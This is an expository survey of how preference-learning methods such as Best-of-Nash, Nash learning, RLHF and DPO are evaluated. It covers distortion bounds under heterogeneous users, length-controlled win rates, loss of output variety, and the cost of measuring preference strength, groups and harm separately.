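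In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) used one model to select responses and an unrelated model to judge them. Their Best-of-Nash method draws 64 responses to a prompt, compares every pair with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, and samples a response from the Nash equilibrium of the resulting preference table. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the chosen response with a reference answer from the dataset. The results also include a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

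| Dataset | Starting model | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

Gains of 10 to 25 points under an independent judge are good evidence that selection did more than exploit the preference model. But the paper does not report win rates under the preference model, so readers cannot calculate how much the gains shrank under the independent judge. The differences between the two selection rules are too small to interpret with 100 prompts per dataset. The two rules often chose the same response, because one response beat all the others in 74% of the samples examined.

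The paper also proves bounds on how much errors in the preference model can harm the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy, and let $C$ be 1 divided by the probability of that policy's rarest response. With enough samples, Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most $3\varepsilon C$ under the true preferences. No method with the same access can guarantee a gap below $\varepsilon C/(2\sqrt2)$.

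With ten equally likely responses and an error of 2 percentage points, the upper limit is 0.6, so a rival could win up to 80% of the time. The worst case for any method is at least 0.07, which means a rival wins at least 53.5% of the time. Small average errors can do this much harm because an optimised policy may concentrate on the few responses the model misjudges. For free text, $C$ is so large that the upper limit guarantees nothing.

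Few of these experiments also collect human judgements. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected crowdsourced votes on policies trained with different reward models, but they did so to compare the reward models. The human test of AAD compared decoding methods. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated AlpacaFarm's design by training policies with the same methods on simulated and human preferences and comparing the two rankings. It is therefore largely untested whether rankings of DPO, IPO and the game-based methods under a simulated oracle would hold if the policies were retrained on human labels.

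## What a single win rate hides: differing users, length and variety

Even an oracle that predicts exactly what share of people prefer each response could be a poor guide to which policy serves them best, because that share does not depend on how much each person gains or loses. A win rate also does not directly measure how long a policy's answers are or how much they vary between samples.

### Pooled preferences and average utility

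Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If all users choose the response they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.06 and B's is 0.40. An oracle fitted to these choices pools all the users into one probability, and a method that maximises win rate under it will learn to give A.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss by a method's *distortion*:

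$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{highest average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method learns}}.$$

A method with a distortion of 1 loses nothing. In the example, the ratio is 0.40/0.06, or about 6.7. A method's overall distortion is its largest ratio over all possible populations of users, given unlimited comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the user's utilities times a constant $s$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) in place of rewards. A larger $s$ means that people choose what they value more consistently. If a user would choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6. At that value A wins only 37% of comparisons in the example, because the users who slightly prefer A often choose B by mistake. A wins a majority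 only if $s$ is above about 16. Noise in people's choices therefore gives some information about how much they care.

When users differ, win rates are not enough to identify the response with the highest average utility. Suppose 18.7% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. With $s=4.6$, every response wins 50% of its comparisons with every other. The first response has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but a method given only these win rates can find the best response only by luck.

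Using populations like this one, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many possible responses. This is 2.34 for $s=4.6$ and 5.0 for $s=10$. Nash learning achieves the limit exactly, while reward-based training (RLHF) and DPO do not:

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit on KL divergence |
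|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(s)$ | $D(s)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Above $D(s)$, at most $D(s)^2$; at least about $s$ when $s$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $s$ |

RLHF and DPO share a row because they have the same ideal solution. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of both methods with a divergence limit has no upper bound.

### Why Nash learning has the better guarantee

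The limit comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. With $s=4.6$, a utility gap of 0.01 moves a user's choice probability 1.15 points away from 50%, but a gap of 1 moves it only 49 points. Per unit of utility, weak preferences can therefore count $D(s)=2.34$ times as much as strong ones. A policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with a rival is thus guaranteed at least $1/D(s)$ of the rival's average utility, or 43% here, so the winner may give users less than half as much value as the loser.

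A Nash equilibrium policy cannot lose to the allowed policy with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most $D(s)$ by the inequality.

RLHF gives no such guarantee. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the other responses in the data. The response with the highest Borda count may lose to the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare each of these two responses with the average response in the data, which uses the inequality twice and gives the square of $D(s)$.

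*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Nash learning and DPO can favour different responses. Half the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. (These utilities are not limited to the range from 0 to 1.) Response 2 has the highest average utility and narrowly beats both others, so Nash learning chooses it. But response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, 57.5% of the time compared with 52.0%. DPO favours response 2 if response 3 makes up 2% of the training data and the other two share the rest equally, but it favours response 1 if response 3 makes up 4%.

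The loss can be much larger when a divergence limit rules out the response that dominates the data. Gölz and colleagues' proof uses a case like the following. Let $s=10$, and let 99.9% of users value responses *a*, *b* and *c* at 0.1, 0 and 1. The remaining 0.1% value only *b*, at 1. The data contain *c* 2,000 times as often as *a* or *b*, so the rewards of *a* and *b* depend mostly on how often they beat *c*. Response *b* does so 0.10% of the time and *a* only 0.06%, so *b* gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never gives *c*, and the divergence limit is log 2, the trained policy can only choose between *a* and *b*. RLHF chooses *b*, with an average utility of 0.001, although *a* would have given 0.1. Nash learning compares *a* and *b* directly, and *a* wins 73% of the time.

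Nash learning does not solve the underlying problem. With only two responses it follows the majority, as RLHF does, so it would also choose A in the 60/40 example. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so both methods favour them, although long and short summaries each have a third more utility on average.

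These guarantees concern the worst case for a single prompt, and Gölz and colleagues trained no language models. They also did not determine how large RLHF's distortion can be under a divergence limit when the training pairs come from the reference policy.

### Finding out how much people care

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys several kinds of information that could reveal how strong preferences are, including two comparisons from the same person, a choice of the best of three responses, and the time a person takes to decide. In the 60/40 example with $s=20$, A wins 53% of the time. If each person compared A and B twice and answered independently each time, those who slightly prefer A would contradict themselves about 21% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never would. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels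 from the same user to correct DPO's objective, but the correction is approximate.

A more direct approach is to ask labellers how much better one response is than the other. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers estimated that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a winner.

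Whitfill and Slocum also ran an oracle experiment. A reward model labelled pairs of responses, and two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were trained on them for one epoch. One copy was trained using DPO, with labels showing only which response won, and the other using a DPO variant, with labels giving the size of the reward gap. The second copy's gain in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger. Average reward suits a method trained on reward gaps, and the experiment did not compare the two copies by oracle win rate.

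With the human labels, DPO and the variant picked the preferred response about equally often on new pairs (51.1% and 51.6%). When the researchers weighted each pair by what the labellers would pay, the variant's lead widened to 56.7% against 52.8%.

Even with payments, it is unclear how to compare one person with another. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, which treats everyone as caring equally overall. This is reasonable for their purpose of weighing one prompt against another for a single developer. But if one group cared more than another about every prompt, this method would remove part of the difference between them.

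A third option is to record which groups users belong to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used a survey in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. They turned each training respondent's ratings into a single comparison, then measured average utility from held-out respondents' ratings. The table gives the average distortion in whichever of six overlapping groups fared worst.

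| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |
| Untrained policy that picks a coffee at random | 1.12 |
| Policy that uses group membership | 1.08 |

Nash learning raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups, so its worst-off group did worse than it would have with random coffee. A win rate over all respondents would have shown only the improvement. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample from the same survey, so groups chosen without that knowledge might differ less.

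### How much of a gain is length

Concern about length predates most of the experiments described here. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested a reward based only on response length. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), that reward reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

Benchmarks now often report a length-controlled win rate. A typical calculation fits the judge's verdicts with

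$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})}=a+b\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and then sets $\Delta$ to zero. If $a=0.2$, $b=0.8$ and a policy's answers are one unit longer than its rival's, it wins 73% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 55%.

Length control can lower win rates a great deal without changing which method leads. In *MaPPO* (2025), a new method raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.0% to 62.1%. With length control, the scores fell to 33.8% and 39.1%, but the gain was slightly larger, at 5.3 points instead of 5.1. Both policies wrote more than 3,000 tokens per answer, so length had inflated both scores about equally. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) controlled for formatting as well as length, which lowered the win rates of policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points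 and left their order unchanged.

Controlling for answer length sometimes changes how methods rank. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a method in four combinations of model and dataset. The method had the highest length-controlled win rate in all four but the highest raw win rate in only three. In the fourth, its answers were much shorter than the other methods', and controlling for length raised its win rate from 47.6% to 53.4%.

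Methods that produce longer answers don't necessarily win more often. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports win rate and answer length for 12 preference methods applied to the same fine-tuned model. The correlation between the two is only 0.14. CPO wrote the longest answers, at 1,588 tokens, and won 36.0% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, while SimPO won 47.0% with half as many tokens.

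If a better explanation needs more words, the length-control regression may attribute part of its quality to length. Preventing answers from growing during training is a stronger test. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A length-aware version raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so longer answers cannot explain that gain.

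### Win rate and variety

Win rate does not reward variety, because no mixture of responses can score higher against a fixed opponent than the single best response. If an oracle rates ten story ideas as equally good, a policy that always gives the same one has the same win rate against every opponent as a policy that gives all ten equally often. But a user who asks the first policy for a story idea in ten separate chats gets the same idea each time.

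Differences between users also do more harm when a policy loses variety. In the 60/40 example, a user who dislikes A can ask again, but a policy that only gives A will never produce B. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that a policy concentrated on the best response for one weighting of criteria, such as helpfulness and style, loses value for users with another weighting unless the two weightings share a best response.

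By 2024, Kirk and colleagues had reported a loss of variety in summaries. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced such losses through 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, using 15 tasks and four measures of variety. Two versions trained with the same sequence of methods lost different amounts of variety because their data differed. Comparing methods on variety therefore requires matched data, just as comparing them on win rate does.

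*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) has a suitable design. It compares variants of DPO trained from the same starting model with the same settings, and reports win rates judged by GPT-4 alongside three measures of variety: the entropy of the policy's predictions, the overlap between its samples, and the share of distinct words.

Preference training can improve quality without reducing variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) found that standard methods raised reward on creative writing tasks but often greatly reduced variety, while a modified method improved both. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), giving more weight to a reward for variety made responses steadily more varied, with little effect on role-playing quality. Two methods with similar win rates could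 therefore differ widely in variety.

### If the oracle defines the truth

One could argue that none of this matters in an oracle experiment, because the oracle defines what is better, so a longer answer that it prefers is better by definition.

The experiment compares how well methods optimise a given function. If that function rewards length, writing longer answers is a success, and controlling for length would change the target. Token counts still help predict whether the result will transfer, because a method that leads only by lengthening its answers sooner could lose that lead under an oracle whose preferences don't depend on length.

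The reply is weaker for variety, even within the experiment. A preference oracle compares two responses and assigns no value to a set of responses. The experimenter chooses to score whole policies by averaging these comparisons, and it is this choice, not the oracle, that gives variety no value.

The reply fails for claims about people, because the oracle is then a substitute for human judgment and its preference for length may be an error. Even an oracle that perfectly matched people's pooled choices would favour A in the 60/40 example. Most users may prefer a policy's answers even when that policy does not serve users better on average.

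### Separate scores and what they cost

One label may also have to cover several qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained a model on each. The policy then maximises the helpfulness score while keeping its average harm score below a limit. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a policy trained this way did better on both qualities than one trained with ordinary RLHF on a single merged preference. The training algorithm also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

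Separating helpfulness from harmlessness is also useful in evaluation. *RMB* (2024) found that, among the ten best reward models it tested, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. A method's win rate could therefore depend on which of these qualities the oracle judges well.

Pairwise comparisons are a poor basis for a harm score. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that even when both answers are harmless, a model trained on pairs has to rate one as more harmful. It gives examples in which the harm model from *Safe RLHF* classified safe answers as unsafe. *Safe RLHF* also collected labels of whether each answer was safe on its own, which should reduce this problem but evidently did not remove it.

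Separate scores may also leave no overall winner. If one method is more helpful and another less harmful, the experimenter has to decide how much harm to accept for a gain in helpfulness. With a merged label, each rater makes that decision, and nobody records it.

The extra measurements differ greatly in cost:

| Hidden property | Extra measurement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Willingness to pay | 6–10% more labelling time, and an assumption about how to compare people |
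| Different types of user | Two labels from each person | Records of who gave each label, and half as many people for the same number of labels |
| Effects on groups | Separate scores for each group | Personal information, and about 20 times as many labels if the smallest group is 5% of users |
| Length | Token counts and a regression | Almost none, since the verdicts already exist |
| Variety | Many responses to each prompt | Much more generation |
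| Harm | A second oracle | Another set of labels, another model and a limit on acceptable harm |

The figure for groups follows from Brodkey and colleagues' error bound, which depends on the number of labels from each group. For variety, *DRIFT* (2025) sampled 128 responses to each of 50 prompts, or 6,400 per method, to measure how much of the range of high-reward answers each method covered. A win rate on the same prompts could use as few as 50 responses per method.
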